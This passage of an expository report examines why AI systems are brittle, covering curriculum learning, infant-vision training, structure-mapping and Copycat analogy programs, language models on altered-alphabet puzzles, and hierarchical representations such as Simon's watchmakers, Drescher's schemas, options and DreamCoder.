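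The order mattered here too, because the networks relied less on shape when Lu and colleagues shuffled the same levels of sharpness, contrast and colour. Contrast sensitivity had a larger effect than sharpness. In a set of smaller experiments, imitating only the development of contrast sensitivity raised reliance on shape from 34% to 73%, while imitating only the development of sharpness raised it to 41%.

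Anderson and colleagues raise another doubt about blur. When they applied a filter that imitates an eight-week-old's eyesight to their infant images, the proportion of simple scenes hardly changed. The images were already simple because of where the babies were looking. Experiments that blur ordinary photographs may therefore imitate the wrong part of a baby's experience.

*Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from real infants instead. Networks trained on video from babies aged 2 to 4 months, then 6 to 8, then 10 to 12, did better on later tasks, such as classifying actions, than networks trained in the reverse order. They did better mostly because the youngest babies' video was simple and changed slowly. This advantage shrank with longer training, as it would in the cow example with mixed pictures.

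A baby's view is not generally better training material than other data. *The BabyView dataset* (2024) reports that models trained on 493 hours of children's video improved with more data but still performed relatively poorly. All these networks also only classify images. Relying on shape removes one shortcut, but it doesn't teach a system what its actions do or what its goal is.

### The dispute over starting small

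The idea that limits can help a learner first became influential in the study of language. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed the "less is more" hypothesis, that children may learn languages better than adults because they take in less at a time. A child who retains only small pieces of a phrase may find it easier to discover which pieces carry which meaning than an adult, who can remember the whole phrase without analysing it.

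*Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) seemed to show the same effect in a machine. Elman trained a recurrent network, which feeds its previous internal state back in with each new word, to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. In "boys who chase dogs see girls", the verb "see" has to agree with "boys", although "dogs" is closer. The network failed to master the language when it was trained on all of it from the start.

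Elman then divided the training into five phases. The first contained 10,000 simple sentences, and each later phase replaced another quarter of them with complex ones, until all were complex. This time the network learned the language and could handle new sentences. Elman recognized that children don't get such a curriculum, because they hear adult speech from the beginning. So in another version he used the full language throughout, but at first erased the network's memory after every three or four words, then lengthened the interval in stages. This worked just as well. Because its memory was short at first, the network could learn only from short stretches of a sentence, which had the same effect as starting with simple sentences.

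Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not replicate the result. They used a similar network and six languages, most of which added restrictions on meaning, such as allowing only dogs to bark. For each language, they trained the network 20 times from simple to complex and 20 times on only the complex version. Starting simple did not improve the average result in any language, and overall it did worse. Its disadvantage grew as the restrictions on meaning made the language more like English. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, reached the same conclusion about starting with limited memory.

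One difference between the experiments may explain the conflict. Elman's initial weights were between −0.001 and 0.001, while Rohde and Plaut's were between −1 and 1. A typical unit outputs 0.5 when it receives no input. A single active input raises the output to 0.50025 through a weight of 0.001, and to 0.73 through a weight of 1. With tiny weights, the network's memory of the previous words is therefore almost the same whatever those words were, which makes it hard to learn that "see" depends on "boys". But Elman reported repeating both his failure and his success with various starting weights and learning rates, so this may not be the whole explanation.

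Either way, Rohde and Plaut's successes disprove the strong claim that such a network has to start small. Rohde and Plaut suggested that networks learn simple regularities before complex ones without any help. Their results don't settle whether limited memory helps children, who may learn languages better than adults for many other reasons.

Marcus (1999), in a reply titled *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, addressed another part of their argument, whether such networks remove the need for learning mechanisms specific to language. This question is separate from the order of training, because a network could learn equally well in any order and still be unable to learn everything a child does.

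### When a curriculum helps a machine

In 2009 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularized the term curriculum learning for training that moves from easy examples to hard ones. In one experiment, a network that first learned regular shapes such as circles and squares did better on more varied ones such as ellipses and rectangles.

Later results conflicted, so Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained more than 25,000 networks to find out why in *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020). They defined a curriculum as a difficulty score for each example, a schedule for how many examples to include at each stage, and an order. A network might start with the easiest 20% of the pictures and have all of them by the time training is 80% complete. They compared easy-first training with hard-first training, adding pictures at random, and ordinary training on the whole set.

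None of the orders did significantly better than ordinary training on standard image collections. Putting easy examples first helped when training was very short or when some of the labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues also found that similar networks tend to learn the same pictures early even when nobody puts them in order, which supports Rohde and Plaut's suggestion that learning has an order of its own.

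These findings don't contradict the experiments on infant vision, because Wu and colleagues only reordered a fixed set of examples and excluded methods such as gradually increasing image resolution. If a network sees easy pictures of cows on grass before harder ones, the grass is still just as useful for recognizing cows. Hiding the background changes which feature the network can learn first. A curriculum seems most likely to reduce brittleness when its early stages remove a shortcut, but the developer then has to know which shortcut to remove.

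Evidence is mixed on whether the order of training examples matters for language models. A fair test has to keep the examples, training objective and budget the same. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) sets out such a test for mathematical reasoning, comparing easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orders.

*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) compared a curriculum with random order for training models to design neural networks. The curriculum did little to improve the best result but made training more dependable. At three of five steps, random order reached about the same best score or a higher one, and the curriculum had a clear advantage at only one, by 0.322 to 0.258. Results under random order varied more from one pass through the data to the next, and after one pass none of the model's 15 designs worked.

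Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, a column based largely on Melanie Mitchell's views, argues that language models learn backwards, because they start with language and try to extract concepts from it, whereas babies form concepts first and learn the words later. A baby has seen and handled the same few cups for months before she says "cup", while a language model's early training mixes legal contracts with nursery rhymes.

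The contrast is real, but it proves less than the column suggests. As Elman pointed out, children also hear complex language from the start, and networks can learn simple patterns first from a mixture. Many current models train on images as well as text. Learning in a different order might still leave people and models with different weaknesses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people did best at vision and models at logic, as one would expect if each is strongest in what it learned first. But models have also learned from far more text than a person could ever read, which could explain the pattern equally well.

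### How often people miss a useful likeness

People do much less well when a new problem resembles an old one only in its underlying structure, even though this report has so far treated them as the standard that machines fail to meet. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, who published their first experiments in 1980 as "Analogical Problem Solving".

Researchers used a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about 10% of people think of this unaided.

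Other participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so he divides his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. About 30% of these participants then solved the medical problem. When the experimenters told people that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%.

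Most people could therefore use the analogy, but fewer than half of those who could use it noticed it without a hint. In terms of the kitchen example, the others had a suitable description in memory but didn't realize that the situation called for it. The experiment is somewhat unfair to people, since they had no reason to expect a story about a siege to help with a medical problem. In a later study, people who had compared two such stories were more likely to find the solution by themselves, which suggests that varied examples can help people notice what the examples have in common.

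Skills can be just as narrow. "Acquisition of a Memory Skill" (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours. The number of digits he could recall rose from 7 to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered many groups of digits as race times. He could still recall only about six letters, because he couldn't convert them into race times. His skill was brittle by the definition used for machines, except that other people would have done no better with the letters.

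Larger reviews have found similar results. In "Does Far Transfer Exist?" (2017), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet examined research on whether training in chess, music or working memory improves unrelated abilities, such as mathematics or general reasoning. The benefits tended to be smaller in better-designed studies, and were close to zero when the comparison group had also done an engaging activity.

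Such courses last weeks or months and teach one thing, so we can learn little from them about the effects of a childhood of varied experience. Schooling is broader, and Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in a 2018 analysis that each extra year of it raises IQ by about one to five points. The gain is modest, but it suggests that breadth of training matters for people as well.

This evidence supports a weaker version of the third premise than Mitchell's argument needs. People clearly can apply the solution to a siege to treating a tumour, and infants seem to acquire simple concepts, such as "object", before the more specific ones that build on them. But the players in Dubey's original game mostly didn't need to build a new description, because they recognized keys, doors and dangers. When the researchers made these unrecognizable, players became disoriented. The guest at the hob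 may have depended on recognition too, and a guest who had never seen a magnet stick to a pan might have kept trying to heat the aluminium pot.

Defenders of the premise can reply that recognizing a blurry cluster of pixels as a door is itself a kind of analogy, so quick and familiar that nobody notices it. Hofstadter holds a similar view. If he is right, the premise still stands, but everyday analogy then depends on a large stock of earlier cases, which wider training supplies.

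## Analogy as a way to understand a new situation

Whether recognizing a blurry door counts as an analogy depends on the definition. An analogy in the usual sense is a mapping that treats two situations as the same at the level of relations, though their parts differ. In the 1980s the psychologist Dedre Gentner and her colleagues worked this idea out in enough detail to program it, while Hofstadter and Mitchell built Copycat on very different principles. Their disagreement matters for brittleness because Gentner's program starts from finished descriptions of both situations, and a system that has just encountered something unfamiliar may not have a suitable description of it.

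### Matching the atom with the solar system

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, explained her theory with Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. A learner who knows about the solar system (the base) uses it to understand the atom (the target), matching the nucleus to the sun and an electron to a planet. Gentner distinguished attributes, which describe one thing ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). In an analogy, people drop the attributes and try to keep the relations. The learner therefore concludes that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

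Some relations don't carry over either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people apply only the difference in mass to the atom. Gentner attributed this to a preference for relations that belong to a connected system, which she called the systematicity principle. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution depend on one another. If the planet were heavier than the sun, for example, the sun would revolve around the planet. The difference in temperature isn't connected to them in this way.

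The number of shared features therefore matters little to how good an analogy is. The analogy "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. When two things share both attributes and relations, as our solar system and another one do, Gentner called this literal similarity. Recognizing an ordinary door is closer to literal similarity than to analogy, though she considered the difference between the two a matter of degree. When two things share attributes but not relations, as a sunflower and the sun do, the match is one of mere appearance.

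### How the Structure-Mapping Engine works

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program, SME. It takes two lists of statements as input. A simple description of the solar system might be:

- ATTRACTS(sun, planet)
- REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)
- CAUSE(ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun))
- HOTTER-THAN(sun, planet)
- YELLOW(sun)

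Suppose the description of the atom contains only ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) and REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus). SME first pairs statements that use the same relation, then pairs the things in corresponding places. The ATTRACTS pair and the REVOLVES-AROUND pair both suggest that the sun matches the nucleus and the planet matches the electron.

Next, SME combines these local matches into the largest consistent sets it can find. The mapping must be one-to-one, so the sun cannot match both the nucleus and the electron. Adding ATTRACTS(electron, nucleus), which is also true, would create a local match between the sun and the electron. This match conflicts with the one between the REVOLVES-AROUND statements, so SME would put it in a separate, smaller interpretation.

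SME then looks for statements about the base that are connected to the matched ones but missing from the target. Here it finds the CAUSE statement, substitutes the target's names, and infers that the nucleus's attraction causes the electron to revolve. It leaves out HOTTER-THAN because that statement isn't part of any larger structure it has matched.

Finally, SME scores each interpretation. Every match passes 80% of its support down to the matches between its parts, so matches that belong to a large connected structure score higher.

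Falkenhainer and colleagues demonstrated this with heat flow. In the base, water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is greater. In the target, heat flows along a bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. In its best interpretation, SME matched water with heat and pressure with temperature, and inferred that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. A weaker interpretation, with a score of 3.94, matched temperature with the diameter of the containers. The weakest, with a score of 2.44, matched water with coffee because both are liquids with a flat top.

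SME does not retrieve the base from memory, the step at which most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed with the tumour problem. It also does not test its inferences, which Falkenhainer and colleagues regarded only as surmises. Gentner (2025) adds in *Analogy* that comparing two cases can leave people with an abstract description of what the cases share, which can help them with later cases.

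### How Copycat gets out of a dead end

Copycat solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Most people answer ijl, because they see the change as replacing the rightmost letter with the next one in the alphabet. Replacing the rightmost letter with d would give ijd, but hardly anyone finds that answer as good. For kji, most people answer lji. The alphabetical order now runs from right to left, so they apply the change to the leftmost letter. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, uses the term "slippage" for replacing one concept with a related one, here rightmost with leftmost.

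The program receives only the letters and has to build its own description of how they are related. Its concepts form a network called the Slipnet, which includes the letters of the alphabet, "successor", "rightmost" and "opposite". A concept becomes more active when the program finds an example of it, passes some activation to its neighbours, and fades if nothing reinforces it. Activity also affects how easily one concept can slip to another. When "opposite" is active, for instance, "rightmost" can slip more easily to "leftmost", and "successor" to "predecessor".

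Small pieces of code called codelets build the program's interpretation of the letter strings. One might propose that b is the successor of a, another that three j's form a group, and a third that c in one string corresponds to k in another. Codelets compete and can undo one another's work. The program chooses among them partly at random but gives more time to proposals that look promising, so it can explore unlikely ideas without trying everything.

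A number called the temperature controls how random these choices are. It starts at 100 and falls as the codelets build a coherent description. The program explores widely at high temperatures and mostly develops its existing description at low ones.

A lower final temperature also indicates a better answer. Mitchell ran Copycat 1,000 times on "if abc changes to abd, what does mrrjjj change to?" It answered mrrkkk 705 times, with an average final temperature of 43. It answered mrrjjjj only 42 times, but with an average final temperature of 21. To find this answer, it had to discover that the groups in mrrjjj have lengths of one, two and three, a sequence like abc, and then lengthen the last group to four.

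With xyz, the usual rule fails because z has no successor. People often answer xya, but Hofstadter and Mitchell gave Copycat an alphabet that doesn't start again after z because they wanted to study how a solver recovers.

In their fuller accounts of the program, when it fails to find a successor to z, the temperature rises to its maximum and the concepts that describe z become strongly active, including "last letter of the alphabet". The high temperature makes it easier to break up parts of the description that had seemed settled, such as the match between c and z. If a codelet now matches z with a, the first letter of the alphabet, "opposite" becomes active and makes related slippages easier, such as "rightmost" to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor". The rule then becomes "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

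Mitchell reports that many people consider wyz a real insight, even if they didn't think of it themselves. The missing successor makes Copycat take into account where in the alphabet its strings lie, much as the cold pot made the guest at the induction hob consider a property she had been ignoring. But Copycat's answer depends on chance, and on other runs it gives a simpler one, such as xyd.

Copycat also had no memory of what it had tried, so it could rebuild the same description and repeat the same failure. Marshall's *Metacat* (1999), a doctoral thesis supervised by Hofstadter, added a record of the program's own activity. Metacat can detect when it keeps reaching the same dead end and avoid the ideas that led there. It also stores earlier answers and dead ends, so it can compare two answers and explain why one is better. This self-monitoring resembles the metacognitive loop of Anderson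 and Perlis, although Metacat applied it only to strings of letters.

### The dispute over ready-made descriptions

David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter criticized programs like SME in "High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy" (1992), arguing that finding the match is fairly easy once somebody has written down the right facts in the right form. In the heat example, a person had decided that the descriptions should include pressure, temperature and flow but not the price of the coffee, which made the likeness easy for the program to find.

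They also argued that no single description suits every purpose. DNA is like a zipper if one thinks of its two strands separating, and like a computer program if one thinks of the information it carries. Which facts matter depends on the comparison, so they thought a system has to build its descriptions while it looks for the match, as Copycat does.

Giving SME every known fact wouldn't solve the problem. Falkenhainer and colleagues acknowledged that it does badly on large, unstructured descriptions that use the same relation many times, because the number of possible combinations can explode. SME also requires relations to have identical names, so it wouldn't match ORBITS in one description with REVOLVES-AROUND in the other unless somebody had first translated one into the other. Replacing every ATTRACTS with P in both descriptions would change nothing, because SME doesn't use the word's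 meaning.

Kenneth Forbus, Gentner and two colleagues replied in "Analogy Just Looks Like High Level Perception" (1998). They agreed that people revise their descriptions during a comparison but denied that description and matching must be a single process. One program can produce a description, another can match it, and the first can revise it if the match is poor. They also pointed out that other programs, rather than people, had produced some of SME's inputs.

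Keeping matching separate is useful mainly because the same procedure then works for heat, atoms and stories. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) later argued that one-to-one mapping and the preference for connected relations apply to a very wide range of human thinking, from visual perception to reasoning in a debate.

Copycat has no such generality. Its makers chose the 26 letters and few dozen concepts it uses, and it can find wyz only because those concepts include "first", "last" and "opposite". It can also handle only examples that change exactly one letter, so it can't describe a change from abc to cba. Metacat removed that restriction, but its rules were sometimes implausible.

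In *The Copycat Project* (1984), a plan written before the program existed, Hofstadter defended the small world as the "ideal gas" of analogy. Physicists learn about real gases from a simplified one that doesn't exist, and he hoped to study analogy the same way. That is a reasonable method, but it leaves open whether the mechanism would still work with millions of concepts. Mitchell acknowledged in 2001 that nobody had shown that it would, though related programs had compared objects on a simplified café table and designed letters in different styles.

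I think Chalmers and his colleagues were right about what makes unfamiliar situations difficult, and Forbus and his colleagues were right that handling them doesn't require giving up a separate matcher. Neither program shows how a system could acquire the concepts it needs. But Copycat shows that a system with a fixed set of concepts can produce descriptions its makers didn't write, which weakens the first premise of the argument that AI will stay brittle.

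### Language models and altered alphabets

Language models learn their concepts from text, and nobody designed them to make analogies. In "Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak (of the tumour experiments) and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 could match or beat people at several kinds of analogy problem without being trained on them.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) describes letter puzzles based on six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, removing a repeated one or sorting a string. Some puzzles added complications, such as a longer or reversed target. GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of puzzle. Another task was the digit matrix, a grid of numbers with one missing, modelled on the picture puzzles in intelligence tests.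 *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli, 2025) confirmed the digit-matrix results with a different model, Mixtral-8x7B.

The ordinary alphabet appeared many times in GPT-3's training text, so the model might have relied on familiar sequences. Hodel and West tested this with modified letter puzzles in *Response* (2023). Lewis and Mitchell then made 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters rearranged, and others made of symbols. They gave puzzles using these alphabets to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and always showed the alphabet in use.

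On puzzles without complications, people were right 75% of the time across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. The gap between people and models was smaller on harder puzzles. With three complications, people were right 26% of the time and GPT-4 20%.

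The digit matrices gave an even clearer example of brittleness. GPT-4 solved 81% of the original problems, where the missing number was always at the bottom right, and people solved 72%. When Lewis and Mitchell put the gap in random places, people solved 77% and GPT-4 only 48%. GPT-4 could still locate the gap in all nine positions of a test grid, so it hadn't simply misunderstood the layout.

### Was the problem analogy or counting?

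Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered another explanation for the failures with altered alphabets. Solving such a puzzle requires working out how far apart two letters are, and language models of the time were bad at counting. One of their alphabets began x y l k w b f z t n, and the next eight letters were j r q a h v g m. If qahv changes to qahm, what does kwbf change to? In this alphabet v is 16th and m is 18th, so the last letter moves two places. Moving two places from f, which is 7th, gives t, which is 9th, so the answer is kwbt.

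GPT-4 solved 21.7% of these puzzles by itself. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people. It used code to look up the positions of the letters, though nobody had told it to, and then worked out the rule. When told not to use code, the same version solved 22.5%. GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time.

The version with code did about as well as people, but its score was not especially high. In Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the same paper, it solved 70 of 120 puzzles (58%). Nine of its 50 errors came from ten puzzles of one type, in which it had mostly failed to use code to measure the distance. Results were similar with a second, newly made alphabet, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

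Webb and colleagues argued that turning letters into numbers was a humanlike step, because the model had converted an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. This is a fair point, and their experiment makes trouble with counting a convincing explanation for many of the letter-string failures. But it doesn't explain the results on the digit matrices, where moving the gap requires no extra counting. GPT-4 probably had both a weakness in counting and a more general dependence on familiar formats.

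Newer models do much better. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 1,200 puzzles each from the same scrambled-alphabet test:

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
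| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models scored higher on the puzzles with two-letter steps than people in the earlier study, who averaged 51.5%. Long and colleagues used only one alphabet, and puzzles of this kind had been public for years, so some models' training data may have included similar ones. The wide spread of scores suggests that having similar puzzles in the training data was not enough by itself for a model to solve these.

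Some of the errors may also be reasonable answers. In an example from the 2024 preprint, xklyw changes to xylkw, which puts the letters in the order of the scrambled alphabet but also swaps the second and fourth letters. Given hrqaj, a solver who sorts answers jrqah and one who swaps answers haqrj, but only jrqah earns a point. Repairing a sequence with one wrong letter is similarly ambiguous, and all ten of GPT-4's errors on the two-step version of that task followed a valid alternative rule. The low scores of Qwen3.8-27B (3%) and GLM-5.3 (7%) on the same task might therefore partly reflect a different choice of rule.

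GPT-5.4's result is strong evidence against the claim that wider training can never produce this kind of analogy. The model has no Slipnet or codelets, and it did far better than people on puzzles from the domain Hofstadter designed to capture the essence of analogy. But the objection to SME's ready-made descriptions also applies to these tests. The solver knows from the question that there is an analogy to find, which strings to compare and which alphabet to use. Someone in an unfamiliar situation usually has to work all of this out alone.

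### Relations inside a network

A model can reach correct answers by representing relations or by some other method, so researchers have also examined how models work internally. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) studied small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on an artificial task. The networks learned to make analogies later than they learned to memorize or combine facts, and whether they learned to make analogies depended more on the details of training than the other two abilities did.

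In the successful networks' representations, the same relation had a similar geometry in both domains. In a simplified example where two numbers represent each item, the sun might be (1, 5) and a planet (1, 2), while the nucleus is (8, 5) and an electron (8, 2). The step from sun to planet is the same as the step from nucleus to electron, so a network can complete the analogy by adding that step to the nucleus. The study found related patterns in the layers of large language models.

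Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied simple patterns in which, for example, the third item repeats the first. They found evidence that early parts of the network represent each item by its role in the pattern, middle parts predict which role comes next, and later parts retrieve the item that fills it. A network that works with roles can repeat an item it has never seen in that pattern. Marcus's digit-copying network couldn't do anything comparable, because what it learned about one position didn't transfer to another.

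These mechanisms are much simpler than what the solar-system analogy requires. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) notes that most earlier evidence for internal representations of relations came from easy tasks, such as finding opposites. According to *Feature Resemblance* (2026), how transformers make analogies in general is still an open problem.

### When an analogy misleads

An analogy can make a situation harder to understand if a surface likeness brings the wrong case to mind. In one story problem that Lewis and Mitchell used, a mule sees some pears on a window sill. He suspects they are rotten and wants to check, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver has to choose which of two stories about a girl in a record shop is more similar to this one.

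In one story, the girl suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but can't afford them. In the other, she wants the records, can't afford them, and consoles herself by thinking they are probably boring. The first is the right answer, because the mule wanted to test a suspicion and didn't console himself. The second fits Aesop's fable of the fox who decided that the grapes were sour, which a reader may recall because it is also about an animal that can't reach some fruit.

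Even the order of the answers affected GPT-4. In the original data from Webb, Holyoak and Lu, it chose correctly in 16 of 18 problems when the right story came first but in only 11 when it came second. The skin-disease program that diagnosed measles in a rusty car made the same kind of error as in the fable, but a more extreme one, because it matched the spots and ignored everything that makes them a symptom. Language models have also mistaken unfamiliar games for familiar ones, as a later section describes.

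Matching relations instead of appearances reduces such errors but doesn't prevent them. In the solar system, the planets attract one another as well as the sun, and this attraction is part of the same connected system of masses and forces as their orbits. Someone who extends the analogy to an atom with several electrons will conclude that the electrons attract one another, when they actually repel. SME would not reject this inference unless the description of the atom already contradicted it.

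Copycat's temperature is similarly limited because it measures how well the parts of a description fit together, and a wrong description can also be coherent. Coherence may be the only way to judge a description in a letter puzzle, but in a kitchen or a laboratory, a person can use the analogy to predict what will happen, test the prediction, and look for a better comparison if it fails.

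## Building complex representations from simple ones

Copycat's makers had to supply the concepts it used. A system might instead build new concepts from ones it already has, as the guest at the induction hob combined "pot" with "magnetic". The result is a hierarchical representation, in which complex concepts or actions consist of simpler ones that the system can reuse.

The classic argument for hierarchy comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, the watchmaker has to put down his work, and anything unfinished falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, so he has to start over. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so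 he loses only the unit he was working on.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch on about 43 of every million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Hora has to complete 111 units per watch, but nine out of ten attempts at a unit succeed (0.99¹⁰). Simon roughly estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, since Tempus adds a part 2.3 million times per watch on average and Hora about 1,170 times.

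Simon applied the argument to evolution and to problem solving, where a partial result recognizable as progress serves as a stable unit. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each has 10²⁰ combinations, and a thief would have to try about half of them. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all.

Hierarchy also makes a system easier to understand. Simon described a building whose rooms have thick walls but are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Within hours, all the cubicles in a room reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last for days, so one thermometer per room is then enough. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, because the parts of a unit affect one another strongly but the units affect one another only weakly. He thought many natural and social systems are like this, but admitted that people may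 fail to notice or understand the ones that aren't.

### How much subgoals save

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that needs a plan. Suppose a robot must make 20 moves, with four options for each. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences. Now suppose it knows four subgoals, one every five moves, and the fourth is the final goal. Each stretch has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, so the robot needs at most 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 trials.

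This calculation assumes that the subgoals lie on a route to the goal and that the robot can tell when it has reached one, as the thief can from the click. It also leaves out the work of finding the subgoals. A programmer can supply them for a familiar task, but in an unfamiliar situation the system has to find them itself or use ones it learned elsewhere.

### A concept for things out of sight

Gary Drescher, an AI researcher at MIT, wanted a program to build such knowledge from almost nothing. He followed the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought infants construct their ideas of objects and space gradually, by learning what their actions do. Drescher described his program, the schema mechanism, in his 1991 book "Made-Up Minds". *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (Ramstad, 1993) explains it in detail and reports an independent version.

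The program controls a simulated robot with one hand and a movable eye in a world of 49 squares. It has ten actions, such as closing the hand or shifting its gaze left, and receives about 140 signals that are either on or off. It starts with no information about which signals go with which actions.

A schema is a prediction that a certain action will have a certain result when certain signals are on or off. There are 140 signals, and a schema can require each one to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. That makes more than 10⁶⁶ possible sets of conditions, far too many to test, so the program builds its schemas in stages. First it looks for results that follow one action more often than they follow others, such as the signal for "holding something" coming on after the robot closes its hand. A schema based on this alone is unreliable, because there is usually nothing to grasp. The program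 then compares the times the schema worked with the times it failed, and finds that it works much more often when the robot feels something at its fingers. It adds this condition to make a new, more reliable schema.

The program can link reliable schemas into chains, where the result of one provides the conditions for the next. When these chains usually lead to a particular state, such as having its hand in a certain place, the program creates a new action for reaching that state. It can then use this action as a single step in other schemas.

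The program can also create new signals. Suppose an object moves among four positions, staying in each for about 200 steps on average. A schema predicting that the robot will see the object when it looks at a particular position is right only about a quarter of the time. But if the prediction has just come true, it will probably come true again soon. When the program finds a schema that is unreliable in general but reliable after a recent success, it creates a signal for the unknown condition that makes the schema work. Here, the condition is that the object is at that position, whether or not the robot is looking. In *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning*, Drescher (1987) suggested that infants might come to recognize in a similar way that objects continue to exist when hidden.

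Drescher emphasized that these new elements are more than logical combinations of old ones. They represent things the original signals could not express, so of the programs described so far, his comes closest to filling a gap like MYCIN's missing concept of death.

Drescher's version needed more than 4,000 processors. Ramstad rewrote the program from the published descriptions for an ordinary workstation, had it choose its actions at random, and confirmed the main results in 20 runs. All the runs used the same small world, where the designer had already chosen useful signals such as "holding something". The runs are good evidence that a program can build concepts this way, but they don't test whether the concepts would help it in a different world. The program also keeps statistics on every signal for every schema, so the computing resources it needs grow quickly as it learns.

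### Actions that take many steps

Reinforcement learning has a kind of reusable action called an option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) used the term in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* for a way of behaving over a period of time that responds to what happens along the way. An earlier version of the paper gives picking up an object, going to lunch and travelling to a distant city as examples. An option specifies where the agent can start it, which action to take in each situation, and when to stop. For example, a "leave the room" option can start anywhere in a room, moves the agent towards the door, and stops in the doorway.

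The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of the future reward it will get if it starts option o in situation s. If the option ends k steps later in situation s′, the agent adjusts the estimate towards

r + γᵏ × max Q(s′, o′)

Here r is the reward collected along the way, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The last term is the estimate for the best option o′ available in s′.

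Grouping moves into options can speed up learning as well as planning. Suppose a corridor is 20 moves long, with a reward at the far end, and all the agent's value estimates start at zero. With the simplest method, an agent that learns about single moves discovers on its first trip only that the last move is valuable. On its second trip it learns that the move before that is valuable too, so information about the reward takes 20 trips to reach the start. With options that each cover five moves, it takes four trips.

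Programmers can supply options, or the agent can learn them. Sutton and colleagues showed how an agent could improve an option once it had a subgoal, but they did not settle where subgoals should come from. Researchers have since proposed various rules for choosing them. One is to choose situations the agent passes through often when it succeeds but not when it fails. Another is to choose bottlenecks between areas whose parts are closely connected, such as a doorway between two rooms. The second rule works best in what Simon would have called a nearly decomposable world.

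Both rules need experience of the place the agent is trying to understand. An agent can't identify a doorway as a bottleneck until it has explored some of the space on both sides, and it can't compare successes with failures until it has succeeded. So these methods help an agent improve in a situation more than they help in its first few minutes there, unless options from earlier places still apply. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that, after decades of work, it was still unclear what makes a good hierarchy and which problems it helps with.

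### Saving the useful parts of solutions

A system can also look for building blocks in problems it has already solved. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that receives a collection of problems, each defined by a few examples, and tries to write a short program to solve each one. Nobody has to arrange the problems into a curriculum, because the system solves the ones it can and returns to the others when it has better tools.

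DreamCoder works in cycles of three stages. In the "wake" stage, it searches for programs that solve the problems it is given, starting with those a neural network rates as most likely. In the "abstraction" stage, it looks for pieces of code that its solutions have in common and adds them to its library as new commands. In the "dreaming" stage, it combines commands from the library at random to create practice problems, and trains the network on these and on the problems it has already solved.

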